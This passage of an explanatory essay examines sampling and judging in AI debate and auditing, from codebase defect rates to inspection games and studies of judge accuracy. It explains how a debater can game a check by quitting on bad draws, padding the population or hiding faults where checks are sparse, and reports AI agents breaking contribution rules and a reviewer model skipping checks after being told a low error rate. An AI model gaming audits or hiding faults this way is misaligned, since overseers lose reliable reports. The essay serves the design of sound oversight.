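Alice could still refuse to reveal x if she dislikes the result, which she learns before Bob does. Blum has the two sides sign their messages so that a judge can force them to finish. In a debate, the judge could rule against a debater who quits. Without such a rule, Alice could greatly improve her chances by quitting. At a true defect rate of 5%, she passes the 400-function test only 3.6% of the time. If she knew where the defects were and could abandon bad draws, she would have about a 52% chance of getting a passing sample within 20 attempts.

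### Changing the population

Alice can also lower the defect rate without repairing anything. Suppose 240 of the 12,000 functions are defective, a rate of 2%. If she adds 12,000 one-line wrappers, functions that only call another function, the rate falls to 240 out of 24,000, or 1%. Even a wrapper around a defective function counts as sound, because Alice and Bob agreed that a defect belongs to the function that contains it. If the codebase had 600 defective functions, as Bob claims, adding 18,000 wrappers would lower the rate from 5% to Alice's figure of 2%.

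Splitting functions has a similar effect. If Alice cut every function into ten pieces and each defect ended up in a single piece, the rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%. Bob would prefer to merge functions. If he combined them into random pairs, about 4% of the pairs would be defective.

Even a perfectly random draw can't correct for the padding, because it accurately estimates the defect rate of the padded codebase. Alice and Bob could agree to leave out trivial functions, or they could weight functions by length or use. The table assumes that the original functions average 20 lines, and that the defective ones are typical in length and in how often the program calls them.

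| What the defect rate measures | Original codebase | After adding 12,000 unused wrappers | After routing every call through a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of functions | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of lines | 2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Share of calls | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Weighting by calls stops unused wrappers from lowering the rate, but if every call passes through a wrapper first, the number of calls doubles and the rate halves again. Weighting by lines works better here. Alice could still pad sound functions with useless code, but she would need 240,000 extra lines to halve the rate, and Bob could easily point them out.

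Equity Funding padded its audit population with duplicate loans. About 20,000 customers had loans from the company through its combined insurance and investment programme, but it gave its auditors a list of 50,000 loans. Its computer had printed the genuine loans repeatedly, leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Repeated endings alone would not reveal the duplicates, because only 1,000 three-digit endings are possible and each would appear about 50 times in a list of 50,000 real loans.

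The auditors selected 2,000 entries to confirm with the borrowers. According to Robertson, someone involved in the fraud got hold of this sample, used the computer to find the duplicates, and substituted other names and addresses, including those of friends who would send back a confirmation. With full loan numbers, the auditors could have caught this easily, because a random sample of 2,000 would have contained at least 60 or so pairs of entries for the same loan.

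As a remedy, the AICPA committee wanted auditors to produce the list under their own control, with names and full account numbers, and compare its total with the company's ledger. For insurance, it wanted them to trace listed policies to premium payments to find invented policies, and trace payments back to the list to find omitted ones. Bob could similarly generate the list of functions with his own program, search it for duplicates, and check that it includes the functions he finds in the running software.

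A complete list of functions may still leave out what people want to know. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 software projects. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work, and 50.3% of the violations happened before they packaged the final change, for example when they ran tests incorrectly. Someone who sampled only the finished code would miss those violations, so the population for a claim about how Alice works must include the steps she took.

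### Choosing items by hand

Suppose Bob picks 50 functions and proves that 40 are defective. Like his earlier list of twenty bugs, this establishes only a minimum defect rate, in this case 40 in 12,000, or 0.33%. The 80% rate among his picks is not a valid estimate for the whole codebase, because he went looking for defects.

The auditors of Equity Funding were in Bob's position when they heard rumours of the fraud. They telephoned 35 supposed policyholders, and only six confirmed that they had the policies on the company's books. This was excellent evidence of fraud. But the auditors had taken the names from blocks of policies that employees had called suspicious, so the result could not show what share of all policies was false.

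Bob can use a long list of suspect functions as evidence about the defect rate if the judge examines a random sample of it. Suppose he lists 900 functions and the judge examines 60. If 48 are defective, the judge can be 95% confident that at least about 620 of the 900 are, which is more than the 600 that Bob claims for the whole codebase. Bob's skill at finding defects then helps to settle the rate, provided he is right about most of his suspects.

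The judge can also make some functions more likely to be selected than others, as long as everyone knows the probabilities. Suppose the judge examines 200 of the 300 functions that look dangerous and 200 of the other 11,700. The results might be as follows.

| Group | Examined | Functions that each one represents | Defects found | Estimated defects in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dangerous-looking functions | 200 | 1.5 | 20 | 30 |
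| 11,700 other functions | 200 | 58.5 | 3 | 175.5 |
| All 12,000 | 400 | | 23 | 205.5 |

The sample contains far too many dangerous-looking functions, so its raw defect rate of 23 in 400, or 5.75%, seems to prove Bob right. Weighting the sample correctly gives an estimate of 205.5 defects in 12,000 functions, or 1.7%, which supports Alice.

This correction is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each defective function in the sample counts as 1/π, where π is the function's chance of being selected. A defective function with a one in 58.5 chance is usually absent from the sample, but it counts as 58.5 when it appears, so on average it contributes one. The estimate can be unstable when some chances are small. For example, one more defect among the 200 ordinary functions would raise the estimate from 1.7% to 2.2%.

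Bob's hand-picked functions can't go into this formula, because nobody knows how likely he was to pick each one. Alice and Bob can still use both kinds of evidence if the judge keeps them separate, using the random sample to estimate the defect rate and Bob's finds to show that particular defects exist.

### Mixing random and chosen audits of AI research

Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar mixture for what they call comprehension audits. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, such as a new training method, to check whether they understand work that AI systems may largely have done for them. If they don't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work.

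The auditors would have wide discretion over what to examine. They might choose a project because it is important, or because the records suggest that nobody reviewed it properly. They would also pick some projects by random or stratified sampling to track trends. The table shows how many random audits they would need for a given chance of finding at least one failure.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
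|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers come from the formula for a sample with no defects, which assumes that projects fail independently. If the same overworked team ran several of the projects, the auditors would need a larger sample. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget, and 17 would be enough to detect the widespread loss of understanding that mainly concerns them. If only 2% of projects would fail, however, the auditors would need 228 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure, so they would have to rely more on warning signs.

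The table applies only to random audits. If the auditors drew five of their 17 projects at random and chose the other 12 themselves, the random five would have a 76% chance of including at least one failure at a failure rate of 25%. The chosen 12 might well raise the chance of finding a failure by a lot, but nobody could calculate how much without knowing how good the auditors are at spotting trouble.

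The proposed rules also guard against the kind of preparation that KPMG's staff attempted. The auditors study a project without telling the team, then schedule the meeting too soon for the team to learn what it should already know. If the team delays beyond the deadline, its work is put on hold. The auditors may cancel an audit they chose themselves if the records satisfy them, but they must carry out every audit selected at random, because choosing which of those to cancel would make that part of the sample no longer random.

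### Reviewing answers that nobody flagged

Developers who train AI systems also have to decide which answers to check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver model that answers questions and an auditor model that can flag an answer for closer examination, perhaps by debate. If reviewers examine only the flagged answers, training will favour errors that the auditor misses. Developers can counter this by also reviewing a random share of the unflagged answers.

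Suppose a wrong answer should lose the solver one point, and reviewers check each unflagged answer with probability q. If they divide the penalty by q whenever they find an error, the average penalty for a wrong answer is q × 1/q = 1, the same as if they had checked everything. This is the Horvitz–Thompson correction again, and it has the same weakness, because the variance of the penalty is (1 − q)/q, which becomes very large when q is small.

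| Share of unflagged answers reviewed | Penalty for an error that reviewers find | Variance | Wrong answers needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 900 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9,900 |

With a 1% review rate, 99 out of 100 unflagged errors go unpunished and the other one carries a 100-point penalty. The average penalty per error is correct, but the solver would have to make thousands of errors in training before the signal became clear. Developers could cap the penalty to reduce the noise, but the average penalty would then be too low.

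### How often to check when someone may cheat

Game theorists study decisions like these as inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to cheat and the other chooses whether to spend resources on a check. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, cheating means giving a persuasive but wrong answer. Suppose the solver gains g by cheating when nobody checks, and a solver caught cheating receives D points fewer than an honest one. If the auditor checks with probability a, the solver does better by being honest when a × D is greater than g. If g is 1 and D is 10, the auditor must check more than 10% of answers.

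The auditor also responds to incentives. It gains c for catching a wrong answer and loses k for each check, plus f for each false alarm. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of honest answers is below (c − k)/(c + f). If c is 5, k is 1 and f is 0, this limit is 80%.

In the game's only equilibrium, the auditor and the solver each randomise their choices so that the other has nothing to gain by changing. Fixed behaviour is unstable because if the auditor always checks, the solver does best by being honest, which makes the checks wasted effort. If the auditor then stops checking, the solver does better by cheating.

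| Payoffs | Answers checked | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| g = 1, D = 10, c = 5, k = 1, f = 0 | 10% | 80% |
| Same, but D doubled to 20 | 5% | 80% |
| Same as the first row, but c raised to 20 | 10% | 95% |

Rewarding the auditor more for each catch makes the solver more honest, but doubling the penalty does not, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. Agarwal and colleagues add that models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards as training proceeds. In an experiment with a small coding model, this cut the share of wrong answers from 62% to 29%, while fixed rewards left it at about 60%. On a separate set of programming problems, the model trained with adjusted rewards again gave the fewest wrong answers, but it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems than a model trained with a fixed reward for correct answers. Agarwal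 and colleagues trained each version only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Alice and Bob can fix the number of checks in advance so that the judge can't become lax after a long run of honest answers. If the rules require the judge to check 11% of functions, and Alice gains 1 by lying but is penalized 10 if caught, she does better by being honest every time. The same reasoning supports requiring comprehension auditors to carry out every random audit.

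It also suggests how to divide the checks. Suppose Alice would gain 5 points by hiding a fault in one of the 300 dangerous-looking functions and 0.2 points by hiding one elsewhere, and would lose 10 if caught. To make hiding faults unprofitable everywhere, the judge has to check slightly more than half of the 300 and slightly more than 2% of the others, or about 384 functions in all. With a simple random sample of 400, the judge would check only about 3.3% of each group, so Alice would still gain by hiding faults in the dangerous-looking ones.

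The calculation requires knowing what Alice gains by hiding a fault, which is hard to measure in a trained AI system. It also covers only faults she knows about, since no penalty can make her disclose a mistake she hasn't noticed.

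## What if the judge is wrong about single items?

Even when the 400 functions are drawn fairly, the judge must still rule on each one correctly. All the sample sizes so far were calculated as if the judge always does. Auditors class misjudged items under non-sampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce. When defects are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can report more false defects than real ones.

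### How a flawless codebase can look 5% defective

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Let s be the share of defective functions that the judge recognises, and t the share of sound functions that the judge clears. If the true defect rate is p, the share of functions that the judge calls defective is on average

observed rate = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t).

The first part consists of real defects and the second of false alarms. Suppose s is 90% and t is 95%.

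| True defect rate | Real defects recognised | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.75% | 9.25% |

At a true defect rate of 2%, nearly three-quarters of the functions that this judge calls defective are sound. If the judge ruled on all 400 functions in the sample and Alice and Bob kept their limit of 12 defects, the judge would wrongly flag an average of 20 functions in a flawless codebase, and the codebase would fail about 96% of the time.

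They could raise the limit to allow for false alarms, but the test would then have to distinguish 6.7% from 9.25%. The gap is smaller than before, and chance variation is larger at higher rates. The earlier formula gives about 1,200 rulings, of which up to 95 may go against Alice. That is three times as many as with a perfect judge, even if both sides know s and t exactly.

The debate rules reduce the damage because the judge decides only disputed functions, 30 in the worked run. If nine of those were defective and 21 were sound, this judge would on average recognise eight of the nine and wrongly call one of the 21 defective, so the count would still be about nine. If Bob disputed all 400, the judge would wrongly call about 20 sound functions defective and Alice would lose. Penalising Bob for each dispute stops him from disputing functions indiscriminately, but he could still pick out sound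 functions that he expects this judge to misread.

### Correcting the observed rate

If Alice and Bob know s and t, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

estimated rate = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. An observed rate of 6.7% gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. If s and t add up to 1, the judge condemns sound and defective functions equally often, so no sample can reveal the defect rate. The estimate can also fall below zero. If the judge condemned only 16 of 400 functions, the formula would give −1.2%, which in practice is treated as zero.

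The correction is only as accurate as the values of s and t used in it. Throughout the table, the true rate is 2%, the judge's real s and t are 90% and 95%, and the observed rate is 6.7%. Only the values that Alice and Bob assume for s and t vary.

| Assumed s | Assumed t | Estimated defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 95% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 95% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 97% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 93% | below zero |

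A two-point mistake about t moves Alice's rate close to Bob's, while even a ten-point mistake about s has little effect. This is because t applies to the 98% of functions that are sound, and s only to the 2% that are defective.

The judge could measure t by ruling on functions known to be sound. Measuring it to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 7,300 of them. Alice and Bob could manage with a less precise measurement of t if they split the rulings evenly between functions from the codebase and functions known to be sound. The judge would then need about 1,950 of each, or 3,900 rulings in all, about ten times as many as with a perfect judge.

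The known functions also have to resemble the disputed ones. Suppose the judge clears 95% of the known sound functions but only 93% of the sound functions in Alice's codebase, because her code is harder to read. The correction would then give a defect rate of 4.3% when her true rate is 2%. The judge's accuracy also depends on the debaters, since a more persuasive Bob would lower t and a more persuasive Alice would lower s.

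### How accurate judges are after a debate

Some of the best evidence on code comes from Elasky and colleagues, who used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. After a debate, 8% to 22% of the verdicts were wrong, depending on the models. Combining their error counts with the number of right and wrong answers gives approximate values of s and t. The last column below shows how many rulings a judge with these values would need to tell a 2% defect rate from a 5% one in a very large codebase.

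| Debaters | Judge | Task | s | t | Rulings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 78% | 100% | about 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 53% | 99% | about 1,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 67% | 95% | about 1,900 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 58% | 95% | about 2,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 57% | 88% | about 6,500 |

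With the last judge, a flawless codebase would look 11.5% defective. The t of 100% in the first row comes from only about 75 correct answers, so by the rule of three the real figure could be as low as 96%. Newer models probably do better, and a single function should be easier to judge than a whole program. But between a quarter and two-fifths of the answers in these tests were wrong, and a judge may catch a smaller share of defects when only one function in fifty is defective.

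In some of their mistakes, the judges made up facts about the code. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied, with 99% confidence, that the code treated zero as a special case, which it did not. In another, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, and the judge overruled them because of a bug that the code guarded against. Running the programs would have exposed both mistakes.

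A more capable judge may not be enough. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as large as the debaters, the new judge was much better at assessing answers without a debate but hardly any better after one. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so Bob's ability may limit how accurate the judge can be.

The best format may depend on the judge. In the training experiments of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, letting the first debater answer the criticism helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the standard judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two systems work through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this second format than with debate, while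 stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

These mixed results fit earlier ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges weaker than the debaters on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for an assigned answer. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, a debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone.

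Human judges can be much less accurate than these models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. In the basic debate experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. If a judge's s and t were both 57.6%, the judge would rule about 42% of the functions in a flawless codebase defective, and Alice and Bob would need about 130,000 rulings, more than ten times the number of functions.

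That comparison is harsh on the judge, because about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic and they had only the debaters' words to go on, whereas a judge can run a function. But a judge who has to decide whether a step in a plan is realistic may be in much the same position as the participants.

The errors may also favour one side consistently. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence to sway the reader. These techniques shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI model, so the effect in an ordinary debate could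 be smaller.

The order of speaking had a larger effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Because Bob has to present his witness, he speaks first about every disputed function, so an effect like this would favour him each time. Alternating the order would share the advantage between the debaters, but it would not make single rulings more accurate. Checking physical facts might make them more accurate, since participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may have been more careful readers.

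### Two public disputes over error rates

People also disagree about error rates when the judges are experts. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions for testing AI models. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check its chemistry and biology questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of them. The original expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

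*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the exam, reports lower figures. It puts expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer.

Sampling risk explains little of the gap between 18% and 29%. Even in a random sample of 150 questions, a true rate of 18% would rarely produce a result of 29%, though a true rate of 25% easily could. The gap comes mainly from the different standards the two sides applied. FutureHouse counted misleading answers and conflicts with the literature, while Phan and colleagues counted experts who disagreed. Their figure moved by seven points when they changed how many experts had to disagree for a question to count as defective.

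Later checks have not settled the dispute. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. The researchers had kept only text questions that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning, so the 99 were not a random sample. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a systematic revision of the whole exam that still leaves a set of disputed questions for others to resolve.

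The older dispute concerns encyclopaedias. In December 2005 *Nature* published a comparison of science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. The journal had sent pairs of articles to experts without telling them which encyclopaedia each article came from, and got back 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia, along with 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica.

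Britannica published a rebuttal in March 2006, arguing that many of its supposed errors were not errors and that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' criticisms. It also complained that some reviewers had received only extracts, or text from other Britannica publications, and had blamed the encyclopaedia for omissions. *Nature* refused to retract the article and replied that any mistakes by the reviewers would have affected both encyclopaedias alike.

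Some of this dispute was about the sample, since text from another publication does not belong to the population. Much of the rest was about what counts as an error, since an omission may be a fault in a whole article but not in an extract from it.

*Nature*'s reply is partly right. If the reviewers' s and t are the same for both encyclopaedias, subtracting one observed rate from the other largely cancels out the false alarms. The false alarms do not cancel if the reviewers see only extracts from one encyclopaedia, because they will then wrongly report more omissions in that one. The reply does not help Alice and Bob, who are arguing about a single codebase and have no second rate to subtract.

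Similar disputes arise over software, even though a computer can test it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and found possible flaws in the specifications or tests of 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates matching the number of days in a range, with both ends included. Two debaters reasonably produced ten dates for January 1 to 10, and the judge agreed, but the official test required nine. In earlier experiments with the unrevised tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to the flawed tasks. A list of borderline examples like Alice and Bob's would prevent some of these disputes.

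### Asking several judges

If judges err independently, a majority vote removes most of their errors. With three judges whose s is 90% and t is 95%, the majority would recognise 97% of defects and raise a false alarm on 0.7% of sound functions. Distinguishing a 2% defect rate from a 5% one would then take about 490 functions. If the third judge ruled only when the first two disagreed, this would require about 1,030 rulings, compared with 1,200 for a single judge. The verdict would also depend much less on the exact value of t.

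But judges may share the same mistakes. Suppose 3% of sound functions look defective to every judge, perhaps because they use an unusual but correct technique. A majority vote would wrongly judge those functions defective whether it had three judges or thirty, and a flawless codebase would look more than 3% defective.

Carro and colleagues found only modest gains from voting. After a debate, individual participants were right 61.3% of the time. Small groups of participants were right 62.5% of the time by majority vote, and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. If individual errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time. Among AI judges, panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

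Discussion can make a panel's judgments worse. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. But panels of seven drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Alice and Bob would do best with judges of different kinds who vote before they talk.

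### Planting functions with known answers

The developer could measure s and t by hiding functions with known answers among the 400, as in the test of how many defects Bob misses. Planted sound functions are needed even more than planted bugs, because t matters much more at low defect rates. Neither debater should be able to recognise the planted functions. If Bob could, he would argue only against the functions that weren't planted, and the judge would seem more accurate than it is.

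The choice of planted bugs also affects the result. If Alice and Bob planted mostly obvious bugs, they would overestimate s. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) planted wrong figures in short financial briefs and had an AI reviewer check them. When the reviewer had a limited number of checks, it caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error, such as swapped digits. Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI model that wrote the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 of them.

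### Telling the judge the expected defect rate

Alice's claim could change how carefully the judge looks. In Lijo's main experiment, each brief contained nine figures, and the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the source of any of them. Its instructions were to count a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

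The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, depending on the error rate it was given. In one test, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught all 12 when Lijo gave it the true rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of the briefs and caught only three of the wrong figures, so 22.5% of the briefs would have reached clients with an error.

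A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing. When it did examine the source of a wrong figure, it always corrected the figure. Lijo tested only one model, with the costs written into its instructions, so people or other models may behave differently.

The reviewer's s was 100% in the first condition and 25% in the second. If Alice's claim of 2% had the same effect on a judge, a codebase with a 5% defect rate would look 1.25% defective, and she would win because she had announced a low rate. The judge should therefore rule on each function without knowing the rate either debater claimed or the count so far. Withholding this information is probably safer than adding a warning. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewers' ability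 to find bugs.

### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

Some debate theorists assume that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which. They propose letting Bob replace the judge's answers to any questions he likes, up to that share. Alice wins only if her case still holds after his changes. To keep Bob within the limit, the judge can take a random sample of questions and ask a saved copy of Bob which answers he would replace.

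In the codebase, an ε of 1% would let Bob declare any 120 functions defective, so Alice could defend her limit of 240 only if at most 120 functions really were defective. With an ε of 2%, she would need a flawless codebase, and with a higher ε she could never win. The rule protects against systematic error, but when the claimed defect rate is only 2%, ε has to be very small.

The assumption also depends on which questions are used to measure the judge's error rate. A judge who is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters might steer towards. Random sampling helps because Bob can't fill the sample with the most confusing functions. But if the judge would misread 1% of functions, the sample of 400 will include about four of them, and Bob can dispute them all. If those four are sound and the true defect rate is 2%, counting them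 as defects raises Alice's chance of losing wrongly from 6% to about 40%.

Developers could estimate ε by having a slower, more expert team re-judge some of the items the judge has ruled on. This works for questions where the team is clearly more reliable than the judge. When experts disagree, as they did over Humanity's Last Exam, Alice and Bob have no better answer to compare the rulings with, and can only agree on whose decision will count before the sample is drawn.
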